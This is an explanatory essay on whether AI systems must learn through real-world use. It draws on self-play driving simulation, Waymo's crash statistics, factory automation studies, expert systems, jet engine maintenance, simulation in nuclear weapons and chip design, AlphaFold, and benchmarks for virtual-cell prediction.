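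The researchers also used domain randomisation. They varied the size of each vehicle and multiplied its response to the throttle by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.25. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments.

Most driving is uneventful, and the network learns very little from it. In reinforcement learning terms, most actions have an advantage close to zero. GIGAFLOW therefore discards about 80% of its simulated steps, which more than doubles training speed.

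Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three established benchmarks without further training. It beat the best previous system on each, even though each of those systems had been trained or designed specifically for its benchmark. One benchmark, CARLA, uses hand-designed situations on routes of one to three kilometres. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, use 8- to 14-second situations from recordings of real traffic.

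The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed them all and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into the policy's vehicle, or the scenario started with two objects overlapping. On nuPlan, they counted 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios and attributed none to the policy.

In a longer test, with less random noise and every driver set to prioritise safety, the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents, or about 17.5 years of continuous driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that Americans drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two figures aren't comparable, because the policy was sharing the road with copies of itself that were also set to prioritise safety.

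All these tests took place in simulation, even those based on real traffic. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start where real cars were, but a simple formula then controls their speed. nuPlan's pedestrians repeat their recorded movements and can't step back from an approaching car. The policy also receives a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that their work was "conducted entirely in simulation" and that they can't yet make claims about physical roads.

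### What people contributed to GIGAFLOW

GIGAFLOW used no recordings of human driving in training, but people shaped what it learned. The reward has nine terms, including penalties for harsh acceleration, leaving the road and reversing. The researchers also capped simulated red lights at ten seconds, because a policy that values early rewards more than later ones might otherwise learn to run long red lights.

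The benchmarks also define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another car, while nuPlan has no red-light penalty and rewards steady progress. A system trained to maximise its nuPlan score could learn to ignore traffic lights, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. GIGAFLOW avoided this by not training on the benchmarks, but its designers still wrote their own description of good driving into its reward.

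Later researchers have concentrated on how such a policy would drive among humans. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Copies of one policy can settle on habits, such as who goes first at a junction, that work well between the copies but confuse people. KataGo had a related weakness because its self-play rarely produced the positions its attackers used.

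*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a surprisingly small number of human driving examples improves coordination with simulated human drivers, without elaborate rewards or domain randomisation. A little real data seems able to replace much of the engineers' work here, as it did for Swift, although the simulated drivers are still only models of people.

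Other researchers have extended self-play towards real vehicles. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving policy to a new city using maps of the city, without recordings of people driving there. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a GIGAFLOW-style policy to teach another system that drives from camera images. That system did better than one that only copied recorded examples, particularly when a car ahead slowed to a stop. Its results also come from benchmarks.

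*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) comes closest to a plan for a real-world test. It aims to use self-play for a car in the Estonian city of Tartu, and it tries to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with publicly available software. The policies did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance even in simulation, so GIGAFLOW's success may depend on design details that are hard to copy.

### Waymo's years on the road

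Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009, in a project that later became the company Waymo. The fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. Developers at that time almost always had a trained operator in the car, ready to take over.

Waymo launched a paid taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, more than nine years after the first tests, and initially kept operators in the cars. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported that in their first million miles with no human driver, its cars had two collisions of the kind that people would report to the police.

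Waymo's mileage has grown much faster since then. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March 2026, over a third of them in Phoenix. At the time of Waymo's previous safety update, the fleet was already driving more than 4 million miles a week, fast enough to match its first million miles in less than two days.

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

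| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% fewer |
| Airbag opened | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer |

The first row represents 47 fewer crashes, according to Waymo's safety dashboard, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck. It does depend on Waymo's own estimate for human drivers, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer reviewed. Quartz also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

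GIGAFLOW simulated about four and a half times as many miles in ten days as Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by March 2026. Waymo's software has also driven billions of miles in simulation. In February 2026 the company introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. Such a model predicts what will happen next using patterns learned from recorded data instead of hand-written equations. Waymo can use it to generate camera and laser-sensor data for events that its cars have rarely or never encountered. Because the recordings come from the real world, a car trained in the model still depends on real-world data.

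### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they are no more deadly than human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. The chance of a death in any one mile, F, was therefore about 0.0000000109.

If a car has the same chance F of causing a death in each mile, the probability that it completes n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as this, its makers need a distance that a more dangerous car would have less than a 5% chance of completing without a death. They can find it by solving (1 − F)^n = 0.05:

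n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

The answer is about 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. The same formula gives much shorter distances for more common events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
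| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These distances are minimums, because they assume a perfect record. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Waymo's 220 million miles were therefore too few to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, even if there had been no deaths. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed the threshold of 275 million around July 2026. The threshold is only a rough guide for Waymo because the human death rate includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so Waymo's record on them is already informative.

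GIGAFLOW could simulate 275 million miles in about two and a half days for less than $2,300, but the result would apply only to driving inside the simulator. GIGAFLOW detects collisions but doesn't model their consequences, so it produces no data on deaths.

Even with more realistic physics, rare faults in a simulator can be as common as the rare events it is supposed to measure. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that as their policy improved, software errors came to account for most of its remaining crashes. The simulator recorded some cars as leaving the road because of gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. The researchers found these errors by watching videos of the incidents, and fixed the causes one at a time.

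That method works for false dangers in the simulator but not for real dangers missing from it, because a missing danger produces no incident to watch. The policy then looks safer than it is, and developers are likely to discover the omission only on a real road.

### Does driving show that learning depends on deployment?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods turn into useful applications slowly when mistakes are dangerous, because developers have to start with limited use and expand gradually. They use self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo's cars drove for years with operators, then without them in a few places, and covered large distances only after that.

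One reply is that much of the delay had little to do with learning. When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, California required a trained driver behind the wheel of every self-driving car on public roads. The standard for driving is also exceptionally high, since a system that handles 99 situations in 100 would be dangerous on a motorway but could still be a useful office assistant. Other fields might therefore adopt AI systems at a level of skill too low for driving.

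This weakens the comparison between driving and office work, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because the harm a mistake can do affects how a system learns as well as whether it gets approved. Waymo could not let its cars crash thousands of times to learn what causes crashes, as GIGAFLOW's simulated cars could. The reply is most convincing for jobs where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. In medicine or power grid management, developers would face much the same limits as Waymo.

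Another reply is that the early cars relied on older methods that needed more data. People learn to drive with far less practice, so driving does not inherently require as much experience as Waymo collected. GIGAFLOW strengthens this reply, since it produced a capable simulated driver in days without any human driving data. A modern developer starting from such a policy might need far fewer real miles than Waymo did.

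But nobody has shown this on a road. The test would be to put a driving policy trained by self-play in a real car and record how much more data it needed before it could drive without an operator. In the equivalent test, Swift needed less than a minute of extra flight data, but it flew a short, fixed course with no pedestrians. The 2026 research on self-play driving suggests that coordinating with people will require at least some human data.

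Faster learning also wouldn't change Kalra and Paddock's calculation. A car that learned to drive in a day would need just as many miles to show a low death rate as a car that took ten years. Strictly speaking, those miles are evidence only about the version of the software that drove them, so frequent large changes would make a low death rate harder to show. Regulators can accept evidence from more common events, such as injuries, but they then have to assume that a car that avoids those events also avoids the rarest and worst crashes.

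Swift needed only 25 races to demonstrate its ability, because wins and crashes were both frequent and the crashes damaged nothing but drones.

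## Factory machines and expert systems: what earlier automation learned in use

Driving might be a special case because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Factory equipment and office software are usually less dangerous, and engineers have been moving both from laboratories into workplaces for decades. If these systems also needed real use before they worked well, the danger of driving can't fully explain why Waymo took so long.

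### Twenty-two surprises in the factory

*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* by von Hippel and Tyre (1995) examines two machines that a large computer manufacturer developed to assemble circuit boards in its own factories. The solder paste profiler used a laser to check the tiny dots of paste that would later fix components to the board. The component placer, a robot arm with a camera, set down each component so that its metal legs rested on the dots.

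When the researchers began collecting data, the first profiler had been running for 18 months and the first placer for two years. Factory staff had reported 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and whose causes engineers had found. Users or developers had known about five of these before installation, but nobody had expected the other 22.

For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre identified the information that would have allowed the designers to prevent it, and asked whether that information was available when they designed the machine:

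| Information that would have prevented the problem | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existed in the factory, but the designers didn't know it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The designers knew it but didn't use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The machine's users created it later | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Other engineers created it later | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 22 |

Only five problems arose because existing information hadn't reached the designers. In one case, the placer's camera had to find metal patterns on each board's surface. It worked in the laboratory on green sample boards from the factory, but some of the factory's boards were light yellow, and the camera couldn't detect the patterns on them. The factory staff knew that the colour varied but not that this mattered to the designers, and the designers didn't think to ask.

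In ten cases, the designers already had the information but missed its implications. The placer's designers knew that the factory used solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory because real solder would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. The dabs of paste turned out to be mound-shaped and firm enough to push a component sideways if its legs landed on their slopes. The tape was flat, so the laboratory tests never showed the problem.

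The last seven problems depended on information that did not exist when the machines were designed. Some months after the profiler arrived, engineers elsewhere in production made the plastic film on top of the boards slightly thinner. More of the profiler's laser light then passed through the film and reflected off metal inside the board, which made its measurements unreliable. Users also changed their minds about what they wanted. The placer's operators discovered that they had to adjust component positions very often, and asked for easier access to a command buried deep in a menu.

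Von Hippel and Tyre call this process interference finding. They compare it to testing whether a piece of metal is flat by rubbing it against an inked block, which leaves ink on the high spots. The engineer doesn't need to know in advance where they are. In the same way, running a machine in a factory exposes mismatches that nobody thought to look for.

They accept that a complete and accurate simulation of the factory would have produced the same failures in the laboratory, as long as the factory didn't change. Building such a simulation is hard because a circuit board has many properties, and the design determines which ones matter. Colour became relevant only when the engineers chose a camera, and yellow became a problem only with their camera and lighting. Domain randomisation could have exposed the fault if somebody had thought to vary the colour.

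The study covers two machines in one company, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere. It also leaves out faults that the designers found and fixed in the laboratory. We can therefore use it to understand why some problems escape laboratory tests, but not to estimate what share of problems do.

### Sticky information

It would have been easy to send the designers a yellow board, but hard to know that they needed one. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information sticky when it is expensive to move to where somebody needs it, in a form they can use.

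Information can be sticky because the person who has it cannot put it into words. Swimmers don't usually know that they stay afloat partly by keeping some air in their lungs, and medical experts are often unaware of the rules they follow in making a diagnosis. Information can also be sticky because there is too much of it and nobody knows which part matters. Von Hippel quotes a scientist who says a gravity wave detector is difficult to copy because the crucial detail might be how the builder glued a part, or that his technician always weighs the part down with a copy of *Physical Review*.

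A company may also be unable to use what it receives if it lacks related skills. Von Hippel cites a study of 26 international projects in which one company or site passed its technology to another. Passing on know-how, excluding blueprints and equipment, accounted for an average of 19% of a project's total cost, with a range of 2% to 59%.

When information is sticky, or hard to transfer, people often take the problem to the information. Engineers diagnosing faults in the circuit-board machines moved between the factory and the laboratory about twice per problem, driving two to three hours each way. Tyre and von Hippel explain in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (1997) that different settings offer different clues to the same problem and different resources for solving it. For example, the factory had the failing machine and the laboratory had specialised test equipment.

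Anyone who builds a simulated workplace to train an AI system faces the same stickiness. They must first get the relevant facts out of the real workplace, and they may not know which facts those are.

### XCON and the knowledge of technical editors

At the end of the 1970s, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation tried to put such knowledge into software. Its customers could choose from many parts, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. Technical editors checked each order for combinations that wouldn't work and wrote instructions for assembling the system. They couldn't keep up, and several attempts to automate their work had failed.

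Digital turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built R1, an expert system, which is a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. Digital came to call it XCON. The program took a customer's order, which typically involved about 90 components, worked out what to add or replace, and then drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together (McDermott, 1981, *R1*).

McDermott's team got the rules from Digital's own specialists, who sometimes disagreed about the best configuration and had to settle it among themselves. Each rule had conditions and an action. XCON kept the order and the partly finished design in its memory, looked for a rule whose conditions were met, and carried out the action. This changed the design so that other rules applied, and XCON repeated the process until the design was complete.

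A University of Auckland page translates into English part of a rule that helps decide whether a particular disc can go into a cabinet. The rule's first condition limits it to the stage of mounting options in containers. The page describes such decisions as having a "mind-numbing triviality", but mistakes about them were expensive. According to recollections on the page, installations of other manufacturers' computers were delayed for weeks because nobody had ordered certain cables.

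Unlike AlphaZero, XCON searched very little, because experts had supplied rules for what to do at each step. It also did not learn from its mistakes. Somebody had to work out why a configuration was wrong and change the rules by hand.

The version McDermott's team delivered in 1980 had about 750 rules, and XCON eventually had about 2,500. Some of the new rules must have covered new products, so the increase doesn't measure how much the experts had left out. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. If that accuracy applied to every order, between 1,600 and 4,000 would have contained mistakes. Middlesex University adds that the system later needed expensive rewriting.

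XCON was useful well before its rules were complete, which supports the argument that other fields can adopt AI systems at a level of skill that would be too low for driving. Its history gives less support to the idea of developing systems without feedback from use, because new orders kept producing combinations that nobody had configured before, and the products kept changing.

### Learning by using: the case of jet engines

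Sometimes the necessary information doesn't exist until a machine has been in use for years. The economist Nathan Rosenberg called acquiring this information "learning by using". *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978) distinguishes it from what workers learn while manufacturing a product. Airlines, for example, learned how an aircraft behaved and how much maintenance it needed by flying it.

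The main example is the JT3D, a jet engine made by Pratt & Whitney. Its maintenance costs rose in the first year because the engine ran too hot for its lubricants and parts wore out quickly, which its designers hadn't anticipated. Costs then fell over about a decade to roughly 30% of their initial level.

Much of that saving came from discovering that the engines needed less maintenance than assumed. The first rules for jets followed experience with piston engines, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe as "positively misleading". Airlines had to take engines apart after a fixed number of hours, and each extension of that interval required extensive tests and added only 200 hours. They eventually stopped overhauling engines on a fixed schedule and instead inspected them to see when they needed work. Engineers also learned from these inspections which parts wore out first, so they knew what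 to redesign.

Aircraft designers did have a simulator, the wind tunnel, in which air flows past a scale model. They converted their measurements to a full-sized aircraft with the formula:

F = C × ½ρV²S

F is the force on the aircraft, ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed, and S is a reference area, such as the area of the wings. C is a coefficient measured on the model. It is correct for the real aircraft only if the Mach number and the Reynolds number are the same in the model test as in real flight. The Mach number is the speed divided by the speed of sound. The Reynolds number is ρVL ÷ μ, where L is the length of the aircraft and μ is the viscosity of the air.

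A one-tenth scale model tested at the aircraft's real speed in ordinary air has a tenth of the aircraft's Reynolds number. Engineers in the 1920s could correct this by making the air in the tunnel ten times as dense, and one type of tunnel could raise the pressure twentyfold. But this tunnel also made the air more turbulent, which confused the results. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, later tests exaggerated the increase in drag near the speed of sound. A simulator can therefore make a design look worse than it is, as well as better.

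Other faults appear only with time. The Comet, an early jet airliner, entered service in 1952 and was successful until two were lost because repeated stress had weakened the fuselage. *Inside the Black Box* (Rosenberg, 1982) quotes the economist William Hughes on a similar problem in power stations. Some faults in a new type of generating unit appear only after a few years, so building more units of the same type doesn't reveal them sooner. Hughes thought the best number of pioneering units was often between two and six.

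Software can also depend on conditions that a laboratory can't reproduce. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, underestimated how hard it would be to program its first electronic telephone exchanges for everything callers might do. According to a history of the laboratories cited by Rosenberg, only real traffic could reveal the remaining faults, in "a process that could never have taken place in the development laboratory".

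### What Wright's law can and can't show

If machines improve through use, we might expect their cost to fall as people make and use more of them. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found such a pattern in aircraft manufacturing. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, published by the US government's audit office, gives his law as:

Ȳ = AX^b

X is the number of units produced so far, Ȳ is their average cost, A is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number that determines how quickly the cost falls. Every time X doubles, the average cost is multiplied by 2^b. If 2^b is 0.9 and the first ten units cost an average of $100 each, the first 20 will average $90 and the first 40 will average $81. American aircraft factories in the Second World War improved faster, with each doubling of output reducing the labour needed per airframe by about 20%.

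This pattern doesn't by itself show that experience made the product cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, point out that falling costs can instead increase production, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. Costs can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as better materials from another industry. Suppose outside progress cuts a product's cost by 10% every year, and the total number ever made doubles every year. The figures would closely fit Wright's law with 2^b at 0.9, even if the manufacturer had learned nothing.

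It is usually hard to separate the effect of experience on costs from that of time, because experience and time both increase steadily. To separate the two, Lafond and colleagues studied American production in the Second World War, when orders depended much more on military needs than on price. Output rose sharply and then fell. Ford's production of one armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped steeply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car continued to fall. Across hundreds of military products, they attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time.

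The half due to experience includes workers' practice, better factory organisation and any research that increased along with production, so it isn't necessarily the result of feedback from the field. An early study of Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the war, attributed their falling labour requirements to learning. A later study with better data found that most of the improvement came from additional equipment. Lafond and colleagues also cite research showing that technologies can improve significantly before anyone sells them, which suggests laboratories can make a lot of progress without customers.

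Experience can also be hard to keep or reuse. In a study of Lockheed L-1011 airliner production, Benkard found that the company's experience lost value over time and carried over only partly to the next generation of aircraft.

Wright's law is therefore weak evidence for Narayanan's view that AI has to learn through deployment. The faults in the circuit-board machines and jet engines are better evidence, because engineers traced each one to a cause.

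### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The American nuclear arsenal is the strongest counterexample to the need for field tests. The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in 1992 and has since maintained its weapons through a programme called stockpile stewardship, which relies heavily on computer simulation. The government has continued to rely on these weapons for more than three decades, even though they are extremely complicated, their materials change with age, and a mistake could leave the country with weapons that don't work.

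The simulations calculate how a weapon's chemical explosives compress its nuclear material and what happens next. Scientists based the models partly on basic physics and adjusted them to reproduce measurements from decades of explosive tests, many of them on designs still in the arsenal.

They also continue to check the models using methods that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Each method checks part of the prediction, though only a nuclear explosion would check all of it at once. In some experiments, they set off chemical explosives around a harmless substitute for the nuclear material and take X-ray images as it collapses. In others, they compress small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, or use powerful lasers to reproduce some of the extreme conditions inside a weapon. Technicians also take weapons apart to look for signs of ageing.

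This success for simulation shows that people can manage a dangerous technology for decades without full-scale tests. But the programme's main task has been to keep existing designs working. The old tests would provide less evidence about a radically different weapon, so engineers would have more reason to doubt a simulation of it.

### Why chip designers trust their simulators

Chip design is a closer comparison with AI research, because chip designers rely on simulation to create new products. They simulate a circuit in detail before manufacturing it, because a mistake in the finished chip is hard to repair and a new production run is expensive. The simulator calculates the currents and voltages throughout the circuit, using a mathematical model of each type of transistor.

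A simple textbook model gives the current I through a transistor that is fully switched on as:

I = c(V − V₀)²

V is the voltage that controls the transistor, V₀ is the voltage at which it begins to conduct, and c is a constant. Engineers find c and V₀ by measuring real transistors. Suppose a current of 50 microamps flows at 1 volt and 200 microamps at 1.5 volts. The formula fits both measurements if V₀ is 0.5 volts and c is 200. It then predicts about 113 microamps at 1.25 volts, where nobody has measured the current.

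That prediction is probably accurate because it lies between the two measurements. At 3 volts the same formula predicts 1,250 microamps, which could be far too high, and nothing in the formula would show the error. In a very small transistor, electrons approach a maximum speed, so the current stops growing with the square of the voltage.

The models that chip designers use have many more constants, but they also depend on measurements of real chips. Manufacturers measure how much transistors vary from chip to chip, and designers simulate unusually slow and unusually fast ones to check that a circuit will work with both. This resembles domain randomisation, except that the range of variation comes from measurements. When a manufacturer introduces a new production process, its engineers have to make test chips and refit the models.

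Work on nuclear weapons and chips also supports the conclusion that simulation can replace many field tests once people have calibrated it with real measurements, as long as they use it for conditions similar to those they measured. Swift's developers did this by correcting their simulator with flights on the track where Swift would race. The designers of the circuit-board machine tested it in the laboratory with green boards and tape, but then put it to work with yellow boards and solder.

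Original work is still possible in simulation. A chip designer can combine familiar transistors into a new circuit because the transistors behave as they did when they were measured. A workplace is harder to simulate because people may change how they work in response to a new machine.

### Do these limits also apply to AI systems?

Some of the engineers' failures reflect human limits. In ten of the 22 cases, the designers of the circuit-board machines had the information they needed but missed its significance. An AI system that could check many more combinations of facts might have foreseen some of those problems. It might also have asked the factory about every property of its boards, which would have revealed the yellow ones.

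The designers' choices also depended on cost. Von Hippel and Tyre describe learning by doing as the default strategy, which companies use when anticipating every problem would cost too much. They note that designers of nuclear power plants invest heavily in anticipating failures because the consequences are so serious. If AI made engineering work much cheaper, companies could afford the same care with ordinary machines. Real-world use may therefore be less necessary than the historical record suggests.

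But better reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made. To predict that components would slip on the solder paste, an AI system would have needed to know how firm the paste was and what shape it took. It might have found this in published data or by asking for a cheap experiment, but either way somebody would have had to test real paste. Sticky information is a bigger obstacle when nobody has written it down, as with the journal the technician puts on the detector.

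The seven problems that arose from later changes are harder still. An AI system could guess that somebody might make the plastic film thinner, but it would have to pick out this change from countless others that never happened. It would have a clearer advantage after the change, when it could diagnose the fault without anyone driving for hours between the factory and the laboratory.

How much time AI would save therefore depends on what causes the delay. In the circuit-board factories, most mismatches that existed from the start came to light within a month of installation, so even human engineers found them quickly. The JT3D's maintenance costs took about a decade to fall by 70%, partly because parts took time to wear out. A faster engineer could have shortened that wait only with a convincing laboratory test of wear. Persuading regulators to allow longer intervals between overhauls also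 took time, and an accurate prediction would have helped only if they had been willing to rely on it.

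## Biology: predictions, virtual cells and the laboratory

A cell is harder to simulate than a computer chip. Engineers designed the chip's transistors and measured how they behave, but biologists still don't know what many of a cell's parts do. AI systems have nevertheless become far better than people at predicting the shapes of proteins, by training on decades of laboratory measurements.

### What AlphaFold learned from

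A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do in the cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Even at three months each, those structures would have taken 25,000 years of laboratory work.

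Folding follows the laws of physics, so in principle a computer could simulate it without any of these measurements. Researchers tried this for decades, but the calculations were too large and the physical models too inaccurate. *Starting at Go*, a history of the field, says that researchers had begun using statistical methods based on biological data by around 2010.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the position of every atom in a protein, except the hydrogens, from the protein's amino-acid sequence. It first searches databases for related proteins from other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often requires a matching change on the other.

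A neural network then builds a table describing how every pair of amino acids is related in space. It checks the pairs in groups of three, since the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A second part of the network places the amino acids in three dimensions, starting with all of them at the same point. AlphaFold feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

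In training, AlphaFold was scored on how closely its predicted atom positions matched a measured structure. Jumper and colleagues used structures that laboratories had released by 30 April 2018. They then used the trained network to predict about 356,000 structures that nobody had measured, kept the predictions with the highest confidence, and trained a new network on both measured and predicted structures. The predictions made up three quarters of the new training examples and improved accuracy considerably. AlphaFold could therefore produce much of its own training data, but only after it had been trained on measured structures.

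### The blind test

Every two years since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested how well programs predict protein structures that laboratories have just solved but not yet made public, so the competitors can't have seen the answers. The assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging.

CASP's organisers measure how far a prediction is from the real structure in ångströms. One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. After lining up the two structures as well as possible, a common measure of error is:

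error = √(sum of squared distances ÷ number of amino acids)

Each distance here is between the predicted and measured positions of one amino acid's central carbon atom. The version that Jumper and colleagues report leaves out the worst 5% of amino acids, so that one loose end of the chain doesn't dominate the result. In the 2020 competition, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors, found many of AlphaFold's models essentially indistinguishable from the experimental structures (*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, 2021).

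AlphaFold also did well on structures that laboratories released after its training data ended, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that had no close match in that data. Accuracy on such proteins matters because most proteins have no measured structure. Only 35% of human proteins had any entry in the main public database, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, and many of those entries covered just a fragment of the protein.

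AlphaFold's accuracy falls when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences, because it then has fewer evolutionary clues. It is also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins, because the information it is given leaves out part of the relevant structure.

AlphaFold is good evidence that a computer can surpass people at a scientific task without new experiments. But it doesn't show that AI can work without real data, because biologists had already collected an unusually large and consistent set of measurements of exactly the thing it had to predict.

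### What a virtual cell has to predict

A cell is much harder to predict than a single protein. Its genes are instructions, and the cell copies the ones it is using into a molecule called RNA. Biologists can measure a gene's activity, or expression, by counting its RNA copies. Switching off one gene can change the expression of thousands of others.

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts such changes. Given the gene expression of an undisturbed cell and a description of the disturbance, or perturbation, it predicts the new expression of every gene. The perturbation might be a gene switched off, a gene made more active, or a drug. If these predictions were reliable, an AI system could practise biology on virtual cells much as GIGAFLOW practised driving.

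Experiments can't test every combination of genes in every type of cell. One widely used dataset measures the expression of 19,264 genes in a line of human leukaemia cells after researchers increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. Those 19,264 genes could form about 186 million pairs, and the results might differ in another type of cell.

### Deep learning against simple arithmetic

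Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on this dataset. Five were foundation models, already trained on data from large numbers of ordinary cells. The researchers trained all seven on the 100 single perturbations and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of the other 62 pairs.

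They compared the models with a formula that simply adds up the effects of the two genes:

predicted expression = expression with A + expression with B − expression with neither

Suppose a third gene's expression, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.0 in undisturbed cells, 2.5 when gene A is more active, and 2.3 when gene B is more active. The formula predicts 2.5 + 2.3 − 2.0 = 2.8 when both are more active. It needs no data on pairs of genes, but it can't predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

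All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula. They predicted interactions no better than a baseline that assumed the cells wouldn't change. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were usually wrong when they did. For most genes, three of the foundation models predicted the same expression whatever the perturbation.

In another test, the models had to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was never perturbed in their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of all the responses in the training data.

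The most accurate method was a linear model pretrained on perturbation data from a different type of cell. Pretraining on unperturbed cells helped only slightly. This suggests that a large amount of data on unperturbed cells is a poor substitute for experiments that perturb cells and record the result.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and their results don't rule out better models. They invited the models' developers to review their code, so simple misuse of the models probably doesn't explain their results. *Systema* found a similar pattern in ten datasets, where simple averages did about as well as established methods.

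### How the choice of score changes the winner

Predicting an average can score well because many perturbations share some effects, such as a general stress response. A biologist looking for a drug target cares more about what is unusual about a particular perturbation. Some researchers have therefore argued that the usual scores are unfair to deep learning.

*The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) tested predictions of how a line of human immune cells would respond to unfamiliar drugs, and found that the best model depended on the measure used. A linear model won on a common measure of error. Deep-learning models won on a competition's official score, which gives more weight to genes that respond, and the same linear model was the worst of those that used chemical information. But *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports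 that a simple method equalled or beat deep models on four datasets. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that "the jury is still out".

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six prediction models and three simple baselines on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs. When the test cells came from blood donors unlike those in training, every model's predicted changes correlated above 0.9 with the measured ones, but the models identified only about 35% of the 50 genes that responded most. For new pairs of genes, that share was below 20% for every model, even if both genes had appeared separately in training.

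Results for drugs were also poor. About 81% of the time, two models correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall, but the changes they predicted were less than a third as large as the real ones. Another model got the overall size of the changes about right but predicted their direction no better than chance.

Adding one set of experiments to the training data improved all six reported scores, but adding another set from the same original study made all six worse. A company therefore can't assume that collecting all the available data will give it a better virtual cell.

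### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, holds a public competition for these models. For the first one, in 2025, it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after reducing the activity of 300 genes, and withheld some of the results to test the models. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, but the models didn't consistently beat simple baselines on every measure.

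The competition was also an example of Goodhart's law. It used three scores, one of which was the average error across all genes. Almost every model did worse on this than a baseline that predicted the average cell, but the rules didn't penalise them for it, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two. One of these measured whether a model could tell different perturbations apart, and teams found they could raise this score by exaggerating the size of their predictions. The third-placed team adjusted its predictions to do so.

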